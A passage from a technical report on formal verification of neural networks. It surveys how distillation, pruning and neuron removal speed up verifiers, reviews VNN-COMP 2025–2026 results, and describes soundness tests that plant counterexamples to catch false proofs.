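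- Dropping removes whole layers.
- Scaling changes the number of neurons in a fully connected layer, the number of filters in a convolutional layer, or the height and width of the input image.
- Linearizing removes the shortcut from a residual block, so a block that computed f(x) + x now computes only f(x). Despite the name, the activation functions inside the block stay nonlinear.

R4V then adjusts the neighbouring layers to fit. The new network has no trained weights, so R4V trains it by distillation, in which the new network (the "student") learns to reproduce the outputs of the original (the "teacher"). A steering network learns the teacher's steering angles, and a classifier learns the teacher's probabilities for all the classes. Training took about 11 hours per network on average.

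Shriver and colleagues measure the student's error as the mean squared difference between its steering angles and the teacher's. For DroNet they also report accuracy in predicting collisions.

### Results with four verifiers

The tests used 10 properties for DAVE-2 and 20 for DroNet, each with a 24-hour limit. The steering properties let every pixel change by up to 2 and require the angle to stay within 10 degrees of a target. Ten of the DroNet properties instead require the collision prediction to stay the same. Times in the table are averages per property.

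| Verifier and network | Change to the network | Result on the original | Result on the retrained network | Error relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex, DAVE-2 | all 5 convolutional layers dropped | could not read it | 10 proved (52 s) | 0.062 |
| ERAN (DeepPoly), DroNet | first convolutional and max-pooling layers and 2 of 3 residual blocks dropped, third block linearized | could not read it | 8 proved (519 s), 12 reported false (525 s) | 0.020 for steering; accuracy 0.979 for collisions |
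| Neurify, DAVE-2 | 3 convolutional and 2 fully connected layers dropped | 10 unknown (20,318 s) | 10 proved (2,449 s) | not stated with the result |
| Planet, DroNet | same layers dropped as for ERAN, input scaled to 10 × 10 pixels | 20 without an answer | 1 proved (1,155 s), 2 false (45,423 s), 17 without an answer | not stated with the result |

Reluplex's ten quick proofs may mean little, because two other replacements for DAVE-2, with only 11 and 161 neurons, had the same error of 0.062 as the much larger network that Reluplex verified. Possibly all three give nearly the same angle for every image, which would make them easy to prove robust but unable to steer a car. Shriver and colleagues give no unit for the error. If the angles are in radians, the square root of 0.062 corresponds to a typical difference of about 14 degrees, more than the 10 degrees that the properties allow.

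ERAN's 12 "false" results are also uncertain. Shriver and colleagues modified ERAN to return its bounds on the outputs, then checked whether these lay within the allowed range. Bounds that lie only partly outside the range don't disprove a property, so perhaps some of the 12 results should have been "unknown".

Neurify's improvement is clearer, although Neurify sometimes crashed on the original network and Shriver and colleagues used the best of up to five attempts. It spent about 56 hours in total on the ten checks of the original network and settled none of them. The checks took about 7 hours on the retrained network, so the new approach was still faster even with an average of 11 hours of training included.

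Planet needed the most drastic change. Shriver and colleagues found that it could not settle any property in time until they scaled the input down from 40,000 pixels to 100. A drone using the new network would have to shrink every camera image in the same way. The paper's text gives the result as 3 of 10 properties, but the counts in its table add up to 20.

A student with a small average error can still satisfy a property that its teacher violates. Suppose Neurify proves that the student steers within 8 degrees of the target angle on every image in a region. If the teacher's angle differs from the student's by 5 degrees on one of those images, the teacher may steer 13 degrees away from the target and violate the property.

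### The search for an accurate and verifiable network

Shriver and colleagues also looked for a version of DAVE-2 that had an error below 0.01 and on which Neurify could settle each of the ten properties in under three hours. They tried large changes first, then smaller ones.

| Layers dropped | Neurons | Error | Neurify's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (original) | 82,669 | 0 | 10 unknown |
| all but one computation layer | 11 | 0.062 | 10 proved in seconds |
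| 4 convolutional | 56,621 | 0.008 | 10 proved |
| 4 fully connected | 81,345 | 0.008 | could not process the network |
| 2 convolutional | 77,933 | 0.005 | 6 proved, 3 unknown, 1 timeout |
| 2 fully connected | 81,405 | 0.003 | 10 proved in just under 3 hours each |

The last network in the search was 3.6 times as fast to verify as the original. Shriver and colleagues tried 16 reduced versions in all, and three met both requirements.

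Neither the number of neurons nor the number of weights explains the improvement. The chosen network has only 1.5% fewer neurons than the original. *Systematic Generation of Diverse Benchmarks for DNN Verification* (Xu, Shriver and colleagues, 2020) lists the size of every DAVE-2 layer, so the number of weights can be calculated. Dropping the two fully connected layers removes about 90% of them. But dropping four convolutional layers produces a network with about 64 million weights, up from about 2 million, because 55,296 neurons then feed directly into a fully connected layer of 1,164. Neurify still verified that network 9.4 times as fast as the original.

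Both networks have fewer layers than the original, and so fewer places where Neurify's bounds can loosen. Retraining may also have helped. When Xu and colleagues trained the same small network ten times from different starting weights, the number of properties Planet settled varied. Shriver and colleagues did not test a retrained DAVE-2 with all its layers, so their results do not separate the effect of retraining from that of removing layers.

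As IBP training shows, training alone can make a network easier to verify. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, adds distillation to such training, with a teacher and a student that have the same architecture. The teacher has learned to withstand adversarial attacks, but verifiers struggle to prove it robust. The student's training combines attacks with IBP bounds, and an extra penalty keeps its last hidden layer close to the teacher's. At its strictest, the penalty is

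Σᵢ max{(lᵢ − tᵢ)², (uᵢ − tᵢ)²},

where tᵢ is the value of the teacher's neuron i on the unaltered image, and lᵢ and uᵢ are the IBP bounds on the student's neuron i over all allowed changes. This sum is never less than the largest squared distance between the two layers. De Palma found that the students greatly surpassed their teachers in provable robustness, although they were no smaller.

### Several verifiers on the same reduced networks

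Shriver and colleagues tested each of the four verifiers on a different combination of original network and reduction, so their results do not rank the verifiers. Xu and colleagues compare verifiers more fairly by using GDVB, a benchmark generator that uses R4V to make many versions of a starting network.

GDVB varies seven factors: the numbers of neurons, convolutional layers and fully connected layers, the size of the input image, the range of its values, and the size and position of the region in the property. Testing every combination would take too long, so GDVB chooses a set in which every permitted pair of settings occurs at least once. With three factors that can each be 100% or 50%, this requires four networks instead of eight.

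The table gives the average number of problems settled, with a limit of four hours per problem. Xu and colleagues trained every network five times. The MNIST problems come from a convolutional classifier with 48,074 neurons.

| Verifier | MNIST, 30 problems | DAVE-2, 44 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Neurify | 22.0 | 19.2 |
| ERAN, DeepPoly | 21.0 | 18.4 |
| ERAN, DeepZ | 11.4 | 7.2 |
| Planet | 7.0 | 3.4 |
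| Reluplex | 3.2 | 4.4 |

The gap between Neurify and DeepPoly is no larger than the variation across the five trainings, so the results don't show which is better. Both settled far more problems than Planet or Reluplex. Reluplex did relatively well on networks with several fully connected layers but poorly on convolutional layers and larger networks, which helps explain why it and Planet swap ranks between the two columns.

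These results rank the verifiers on reduced networks but do not measure how much each one gained from the reduction. GDVB changes the network and the property together, so network size alone does not explain the differences. *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (2025) criticizes benchmarks made by retraining or distillation because they take a lot of resources to produce and their correct answers are often unknown.

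### Pruning before verification

Pruning removes parts of a trained network that seem to contribute little, and more training usually follows to recover accuracy. Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, tested weight pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero, and neuron pruning, which trains the network with a penalty that pushes each neuron's scaling factor towards zero and then removes the neurons with the smallest factors.

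The experiments ran Marabou, ERAN and MIPVerify, a verifier based on mixed-integer programming, on the same original and pruned networks. ERAN ran in a complete mode, which adds a mixed-integer solver to its bounds. The networks classified MNIST digits or Fashion-MNIST clothing images. Each pixel could change by up to 0.1, and each query had a ten-minute limit. The table shows the results for the strongest pruning.

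| Data and hidden neurons | Version | Accuracy | Marabou, of 19 | MIPVerify, of 20 | ERAN, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 112 | original | 98.2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | 90% of weights removed | 98.2% | 8 | 5* | 14 |
| | 27 neurons left | 95.1% | 18 | 16* | 20 |
| MNIST, 224 | original | 98.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | 90% of weights removed | 98.5% | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| | 44 neurons left | 96.3% | 18 | 14* | 19 |
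| Fashion-MNIST, 112 | original | 89.4% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| | 90% of weights removed | 88.7% | 2 | 5 | 19 |
| | 27 neurons left | 85.4% | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 224 | original | 89.5% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| | 90% of weights removed | 89.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | 44 neurons left | 87.1% | 0* | 17 | 20 |

Neuron pruning helped verification much more than weight pruning but reduced accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points. Weight pruning leaves most ReLUs in place, so it does less to shorten an exact search. The number of neurons left also seems to matter more than the share removed. When pruning cut the larger MNIST network from 224 neurons to 111, ERAN settled one query and the other two tools settled none. The results were similar for the original network with 112 neurons.

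Part of the benefit came from the penalty during training. When the four networks were trained with the strongest penalty, ERAN settled all 20 queries on each of them before Guidotti and colleagues removed any neurons. They believe the solver could discard many ReLUs itself because so many weights were already zero.

The asterisks mark numerical failures, which Guidotti and colleagues counted as timeouts. MIPVerify returned values that were not numbers. Marabou sometimes stopped immediately with UNSAT, which would be wrong for the images where an attack had already found an adversarial example. Guidotti and colleagues suspect that the many zero weights left by pruning caused these failures, and MIPVerify's developers confirmed this for their tool. Pruning can therefore make a verifier less reliable, although it makes the queries easier.

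For ERAN without the solver, weight pruning worked about as well as neuron pruning. The average time on the smaller MNIST network fell from 2.12 seconds to 0.23 with weight pruning and 0.40 with neuron pruning. On the smaller Fashion-MNIST network, it fell from 2.15 seconds to 0.27 with weight pruning and 0.25 with neuron pruning. Bound propagation mostly multiplies weights, so removing weights saves time even if the neurons remain.

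Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, propose reducing the number of phase combinations directly. They shift biases to make neurons that are almost always inactive permanently inactive, remove those neurons, and merge neurons with similar activation patterns. On a chemical process design problem, this cut computing time by 40% to 50% and gave solutions within 1% of the reference. The task was optimization, which uses the same mixed-integer encoding as verification, but the reduced network only approximates the original, so proofs about it do not carry over to the original.

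### Using the old and new networks together

A counterexample from the smaller network can be useful even without a proved relation between the two networks. Pham, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks*, run Gurobi on a pruned network and check whether the original also misclassifies each adversarial input Gurobi finds. If it does, the search ends with a counterexample for the original. If the search finds nothing, the original may still have a counterexample, so this method cannot prove robustness.

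The experiments covered 160 problems, with 40 pruned versions of each network and a limit of five minutes per run. Removing the smallest individual weights worked best, especially without retraining, even though retraining makes the pruned network more accurate. Retraining also changes the remaining weights, which may make the network's mistakes differ more from those of the original.

*MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) reuses an UNSAT proof in the other direction, from the original network to its compressed version. The tool saves small sets of neuron phases that are impossible together with the query, much like Planet's conflict clauses. It then checks whether each set is still impossible in the compressed network and searches further only where it is not, so the resulting proof is valid for the compressed network.

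Reusing saved conflicts worked better for quantization, which stores weights with fewer digits, than for pruning. On quantized ACAS Xu networks, at least 90% of the saved conflicts remained valid in every case. On MNIST networks with 20% of their connections removed, at least 80% remained valid in about half the cases, but in a sixth of the cases at most 20% did. The average speed-up was 14.1 times for ACAS Xu and 9.2 times for MNIST, although three MNIST queries became much slower. These speed-ups are relative to Li and Li's own basic solver, so they do not show an advantage over Marabou or Neurify.

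A more direct way to connect the two networks is to prove a bound on the difference between their outputs. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) includes a test in which a ReLU network with five layers of 128 neurons learns to imitate a larger one, and the goal is to certify that their outputs never differ by more than ε. The distilled network would then be an abstraction of the larger one with bounded error, so properties proved on it with enough margin would also hold for the larger network. However, the certification must analyse the larger network too, which uses up some of the time saved by verifying the smaller one.

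### Removing neurons that Marabou proves unnecessary

Verification can also guide the removal of neurons without retraining. *Simplifying Neural Networks using Formal Verification* (Gokulanathan, Feldsher and colleagues, 2019) uses Marabou to find neurons that output zero for every input. Pruning by weight size can miss these neurons. For example, if two neurons always have equal values, a third that computes the ReLU of their difference is always zero, however large the weights are. Once the third neuron is removed, the other two can also be removed if they feed nothing else.

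The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the network on 20,000 random inputs and rule out every neuron that is ever active.
2. For each remaining neuron, ask Marabou whether its value can reach 0.01. The query omits all later layers, which cannot affect the answer.
3. Remove the neurons for which Marabou returns UNSAT.

Gokulanathan and colleagues ran 1,069 queries on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours each. Marabou returned UNSAT for 535, SAT for 15, and timed out on the other 519, which alone used more than 2,000 hours of computing. These results let them remove 4% of the neurons on average and about 10% in the best case.

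Gokulanathan and colleagues describe the smaller networks as completely equivalent to the originals, but an UNSAT answer shows only that a neuron stays below 0.01, because Marabou cannot express "not equal to zero" directly. The choice of threshold made very little difference in their tests, so most of the removed neurons are probably always zero. They did not measure whether later queries ran faster.

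Lahav and Katz (2021), in *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, extend the method to more kinds of neuron. Besides always-active neurons, they remove some unstable ones by replacing the ReLU with a straight line. If the neuron's input lies between l and u, the best line is

(u/(u − l)) x − lu/(2(u − l)),

and its largest error is −lu/(2(u − l)). In the running example, l = −1 and u = 1, so both neurons become 0.5x + 0.25 with an error of at most 0.25. The two lines cancel in y = h₁ − h₂ and give the exact answer, 0. But the general error bound adds the two errors and allows a difference of 0.5, which is too much to prove y ≤ 0.25.

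These additions removed few more neurons from ACAS Xu. Including always-active neurons raised the share of neurons removed from 4% to 4.2%. Allowing an error of 0.01 per neuron raised it to 4.9%, but the guaranteed limit on the output error was then 525.1, which is far too loose for most uses.

Much larger reductions were possible on small parts of the input space. Lahav and Katz divided the range of each of the five inputs into eight, giving 32,768 regions, and made a separate network for each region. In a random sample of 50 regions, they removed 82.5% of the neurons on average. Most of the removed neurons had only one phase within the region. The others, 12.3% of all neurons, could change the scores but never the winning advisory, so a proof about a score on one of these networks does not apply to the original. Verifying a property over the whole input space would also require a query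 for every region, which could cancel out the time saved on each query.

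## Independent comparisons and checks for wrong answers

Developers of reduction methods ran most of the experiments so far. Comparisons on unreduced networks show how strong the verifiers are by current standards, and correctness tests show how far to trust an UNSAT answer before carrying it over to another network.

### A yearly competition

Bunel and colleagues published the first common comparison of Reluplex, Planet and other verifiers in 2018. Since 2020, the main comparison has been VNN-COMP, a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules and results of the latest edition, held in July 2026.

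The VNN-COMP organizers run all tools on rented machines of equal cost, and each team chooses a machine with or without a graphics processor. A benchmark is a set of related queries, each with a time limit. Participants choose their tools' settings before the final test sets become public (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*).

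A tool gets 10 points for a correct SAT or UNSAT answer, regardless of how quickly it finishes within the time limit. It gets no points for a timeout or "unknown" and loses 150 for an incorrect answer. The tool with the most points on each benchmark gets a score of 100, and the others get scores proportional to their points.

The organizers usually don't know the correct answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that answered SAT has to supply a valid counterexample. A tool that wrongly answers UNSAT therefore loses points only if another tool finds a counterexample. Otherwise it gets the same 10 points as for a correct proof.

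### The leading tools in 2025 and 2026

The table combines the 2026 results with the 2025 rankings from Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. It covers the main track, which in 2026 had 24 benchmarks, 3,373 queries and a maximum score of 2,400. "Incorrect" includes SAT answers without a valid counterexample.

| Tool | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 | Score in 2026 | Queries solved | Incorrect |
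|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | – | 2 | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 3 | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 4 | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 5 | 5 | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 4 | 6 | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
| Bright | – | 7 | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 0 |
| n2v | – | 8 | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | – | 9 | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | – | 10 | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 |
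| nnenum | 6 | 11 | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 7 | 12 | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | – | 13 | 0 | 254 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN won in both years. Vibecheck, like α,β-CROWN, combines bounds with a search, and its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. NeuralSAT learns from conflicts, as Planet did. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that runs an adversarial attack and then computes bounds once, without any search. It still solved 46% of the queries.

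Total scores can hide differences on individual queries. On the fully connected networks of the 2022 competition, nnenum and PeregriNN both had competitive results, but each solved many queries that the other did not. By 2026, α,β-CROWN was first or tied for first on 21 of the 24 benchmarks.

The competition is not fully independent of its participants. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, and several organizers also entered tools. For three of its image benchmarks, the team removed the queries that a basic version of its own method could prove. This makes the benchmarks harder, but it may favour tools with different strengths.

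### Where the six verifiers stand

None of the six verifiers in this report entered the competition in 2025 or 2026. Marabou took part in 2023 and 2024, and its developers still contribute a benchmark. Other tools still use IBP. Agate, for example, combines it with splitting the input region. Bright's developers list DeepPoly among the methods they build on.

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) allows a rough comparison of Marabou with the leading verifiers, using small networks and a 100-second time limit. On networks with one convolutional layer, the 2024 version of Marabou proved 45% of the ordinary queries, the same share as α,β-CROWN. With two convolutional layers, it proved 22.5% and α,β-CROWN proved 32.5%. The 2023 version of Marabou proved only 7.5% and 5% respectively, so a measured speed-up over Marabou can depend heavily on the version used.

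Results on ACAS Xu have changed a lot since the first reduction studies. The competition uses the ten properties from Katz and colleagues' study and checks the first four on all 45 networks, which gives 186 queries. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per query. These queries include property 7, on which Reluplex timed out, and property 1 on the four networks where Reluplex could not settle it.

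In the 2019 study of four-class merging, Marabou left many ACAS Xu queries unsolved after 20 hours, even with abstraction. Today's leading verifiers finish similar queries in under two minutes, although the properties in the competition may differ and its machines had graphics processors. Abstraction may therefore save little time with these verifiers. A speed-up over the Marabou of 2019 or the Planet of 2017 is weak evidence of the gain a user would see with a current tool.

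### What leading verifiers already do internally

Leading verifiers already tighten their own bounds. DeepPoly chooses the lower bounding line for each unstable neuron by a fixed rule, while α,β-CROWN adjusts its bounds by gradient ascent, for the hidden layers as well as the output. In 2025, α,β-CROWN's developers added a method that discards parts of the search space already proved safe and tightens the hidden layers' bounds again. They report that this can more than halve both problem size and running time on queries about the stability of neural controllers.

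A stable neuron still takes up computing time unless the tool deletes it, as Marabou 2.0 does. The developers who described the 13 tools in the 2026 competition did not mention merging or deleting neurons. α,β-CROWN ran faster when REDNet removed the stable neurons first, so at least the version tested was not already getting all of that speedup on its own.

Merging could also help current tools, but none of the merging experiments described earlier used any of the top four tools of 2026. The team behind CORA developed the interval-bias reduction but does not mention it when describing the tool's competition version.

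One benchmark reverses the usual approach by using ReluSplitter to make some stable neurons unstable without changing the function the network computes. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 queries on the original and rewritten networks, NeuralSAT solved 108, and PyRAT solved 94. The verifiers had three times the usual time limit on the rewritten networks, so the result does not show that the extra unstable neurons did not make verification harder.

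### Planted counterexamples

Marabou appeared to prove every query in a 2023 competition benchmark of vision transformers, which are image classifiers based on the same architecture as language models. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. No participant could find a counterexample to any query in the benchmark, so the scoring rules could not expose the error.

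Zhou and colleagues therefore built a benchmark of networks with known counterexamples. They chose random inputs and, for half of them, planted a counterexample near the edge of the allowed region around the input. The other half became ordinary queries with nothing planted, so that developers could not assume that every property was false. Training then pursued two goals:

1. The network should misclassify the planted point, but only by a small margin, since a large margin would make the point easier to find.
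2. The network should classify correctly the other points that adversarial attacks found in the region. To keep it from forgetting earlier attacks, training reused those from the last 300 rounds.

Zhou and colleagues then ran much stronger attacks and discarded every query for which the attacks found a counterexample. This left 206 planted counterexamples in 26 networks. They are hard to find because they lie very close to correctly classified inputs. The average distance was less than 0.001 in the two networks examined.

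An UNSAT answer to any of these 206 queries is false. The table gives the number of false proofs, calculated from the published percentages.

| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 10 when splitting on neurons, 7 when splitting on inputs | with average pooling |
| NeuralSAT | 10 when splitting on neurons, 4 when splitting on inputs | with average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 | 29 | with tanh; vision transformers |
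| Marabou, 2024 | 0 | – |
| PyRAT | 0 | – |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. Both used a library called auto_LiRPA to compute bounds. An average-pooling layer replaces each small window of values with its average, and the library assumed that the windows never overlap. It gave no warning when they did. The developers have since fixed the bug. Agreement between two verifiers is weak evidence if they share code, because both can make the same mistake.

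Marabou's developers suspected a bug in how it interacts with Gurobi but did not find the exact cause. The 2024 version has no recorded wrong answers, but that record covers fewer networks because this version no longer accepts vision transformers.

No verifier gave a false proof on the fully connected ReLU networks or on the convolutional networks without pooling, the kinds that most reduction studies use. However, this kind of test cannot expose a bug on a query that the verifier does not finish. PyRAT gave no false proofs, but it also proved fewer of the ordinary queries than α,β-CROWN, 25% compared with 45% on networks with one convolutional layer.

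The 2026 competition included a new version of this benchmark with 60 queries. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, gave 14 correct proofs and had one incorrect result. Vibecheck solved 53 queries with no incorrect results. NeuralSAT had eight incorrect results. The published scores do not show how many of these nine errors were false proofs (wrong UNSAT answers) and how many were invalid counterexamples.

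Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, encodes logical formulas as networks, much as Katz and colleagues did in their hardness proof. Half of its 100 formulas are known to have a solution, and the other half are known to have none. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright solved all 100, while SuperSimple returned 14 wrong answers and CORA returned one.

In 2026, the vision-transformer benchmark again produced a result that is hard to check. ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, while second-place α,β-CROWN reported 123. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received the full score. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but it solved fewer queries than α,β-CROWN on each of the ten other benchmarks where it had scored results. Without planted counterexamples or checkable proofs, the competition results cannot establish whether all of ACT's reported proofs are correct.

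### Locating a bug by shrinking the network

Elsaleh and Katz's DelBugV (2023) helps developers find the cause of a verifier's wrong answer. It shrinks the network that triggers the bug while checking that the bug still appears. A network of ten neurons is much easier to trace by hand than one of thousands. As Zhou and colleagues point out, DelBugV can help only after someone has found a query that triggers the bug.

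DelBugV reduces networks for a different purpose from the methods in this report. The verifier must make the same kind of mistake on the small network as on the original, but the two networks do not need to behave alike.

### Rounding errors

In floating-point arithmetic, the result of a sum can depend on the order in which its terms are added. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Two programs that run the same network can therefore reach different results on whether an output close to the property's limit satisfies the property.

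Earlier competitions allowed counterexamples to violate the query's conditions by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this could turn an UNSAT query into a SAT one, so two opposite answers could both count as correct. In 2026, a counterexample's input had to satisfy its condition exactly. If the output missed its condition by at most 0.0001, the tool still received full points, but the counterexample did not count against tools that had answered UNSAT.

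This rule does not remove the problem, because the reference program that checks counterexamples also rounds. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for rounding on CPUs, but they do not say the same of GPUs, which most of the 2026 entries used.

Reduction adds another source of rounding error. Merging neurons adds up their weights, and removing stable neurons multiplies layers together in advance. Even if the original and reduced networks are equal in exact arithmetic, their computed outputs may differ slightly. These differences may invalidate a proof, but only if it holds by a small margin.

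### How a false UNSAT passes to the original

Suppose a property requires the original network N to output at most 4, but N outputs 5 on some input. An over-approximation R must then output at least 5 on that input, so the correct answer for R is SAT. If a bug makes the back-end verifier return UNSAT, the refinement loop stops and wrongly reports the property as proved for N, even though the theory of the reduction is correct.

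A false SAT does much less harm. The loop checks every counterexample on N, so the mistake wastes time but does not produce a false result.

Some false UNSAT answers lead to a true conclusion by luck. If N never exceeds 3 and R reaches 6, UNSAT is wrong for R, but N does satisfy the property. Testing N would not reveal the bug, which could go unnoticed until it affected a property that N violates. Each refinement also runs the verifier on a different network, which gives a bug another chance to appear.

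The reduction step can also introduce errors. Freezing neurons, using interval biases and removing stable neurons all rely on computed bounds. If a bug like the one in auto_LiRPA makes a bound too narrow, the reduction may remove an unstable neuron. Even a correct back-end verifier, run on the reduced network, can then return a false UNSAT for the original.

After an UNSAT answer, a user can run an adversarial attack on the original network as a check that takes little compute. This would catch some errors, but strong attacks can miss real violations, as Zhou and colleagues showed with planted counterexamples.

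### Proofs that a separate program can check

The stronger safeguard is a certificate, such as those Marabou can produce for UNSAT answers. A user then has to trust only the checking program, which can be much simpler than the verifier. According to Elboher and colleagues, certificates can take up a lot of memory because their size depends on the number of splits, and Marabou has to switch off some of its optimizations to produce them.

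Elboher and colleagues' 2025 proposal adds a second certificate for the reduction step itself, in this case CORA's interval-bias reduction. Let f be the original network and f₀ the same network with each bias written as an interval of zero width. Each later network fₖ merges neurons in one more layer. The certificate proves a chain of relations for every input x in the region:

f(x) ∈ f₀(x) ⊆ f₁(x) ⊆ … ⊆ f_L(x),

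where f_L is the final reduced network. Each step only widens the set of possible outputs, so if no output in the last set violates the property, neither does f(x). The checker does not need to decide which neurons to merge, and it can use exact arithmetic.

An error in the paper's own example shows why such a check is useful. The removed neurons contribute between −0.55 and −0.45 to the output, so the new bias should have these limits. The inequalities for Marabou instead use −0.05 and 0.45, which the paper gives elsewhere as the range of the whole output. At the centre of the input region, the remaining neurons contribute 0.7 and the true output is 0.2, but the printed limits would allow no output below 0.65 there. A program that copied them would exclude the true output and could return a false UNSAT. The proposed checker would recompute the interval from the weights and find the mismatch.

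In their 2026 competition report, Ladner and colleagues cite the proposal as part of growing research on proofs, but do not mention an implementation. They describe a longer-term goal of requiring proofs for UNSAT answers in the competition.
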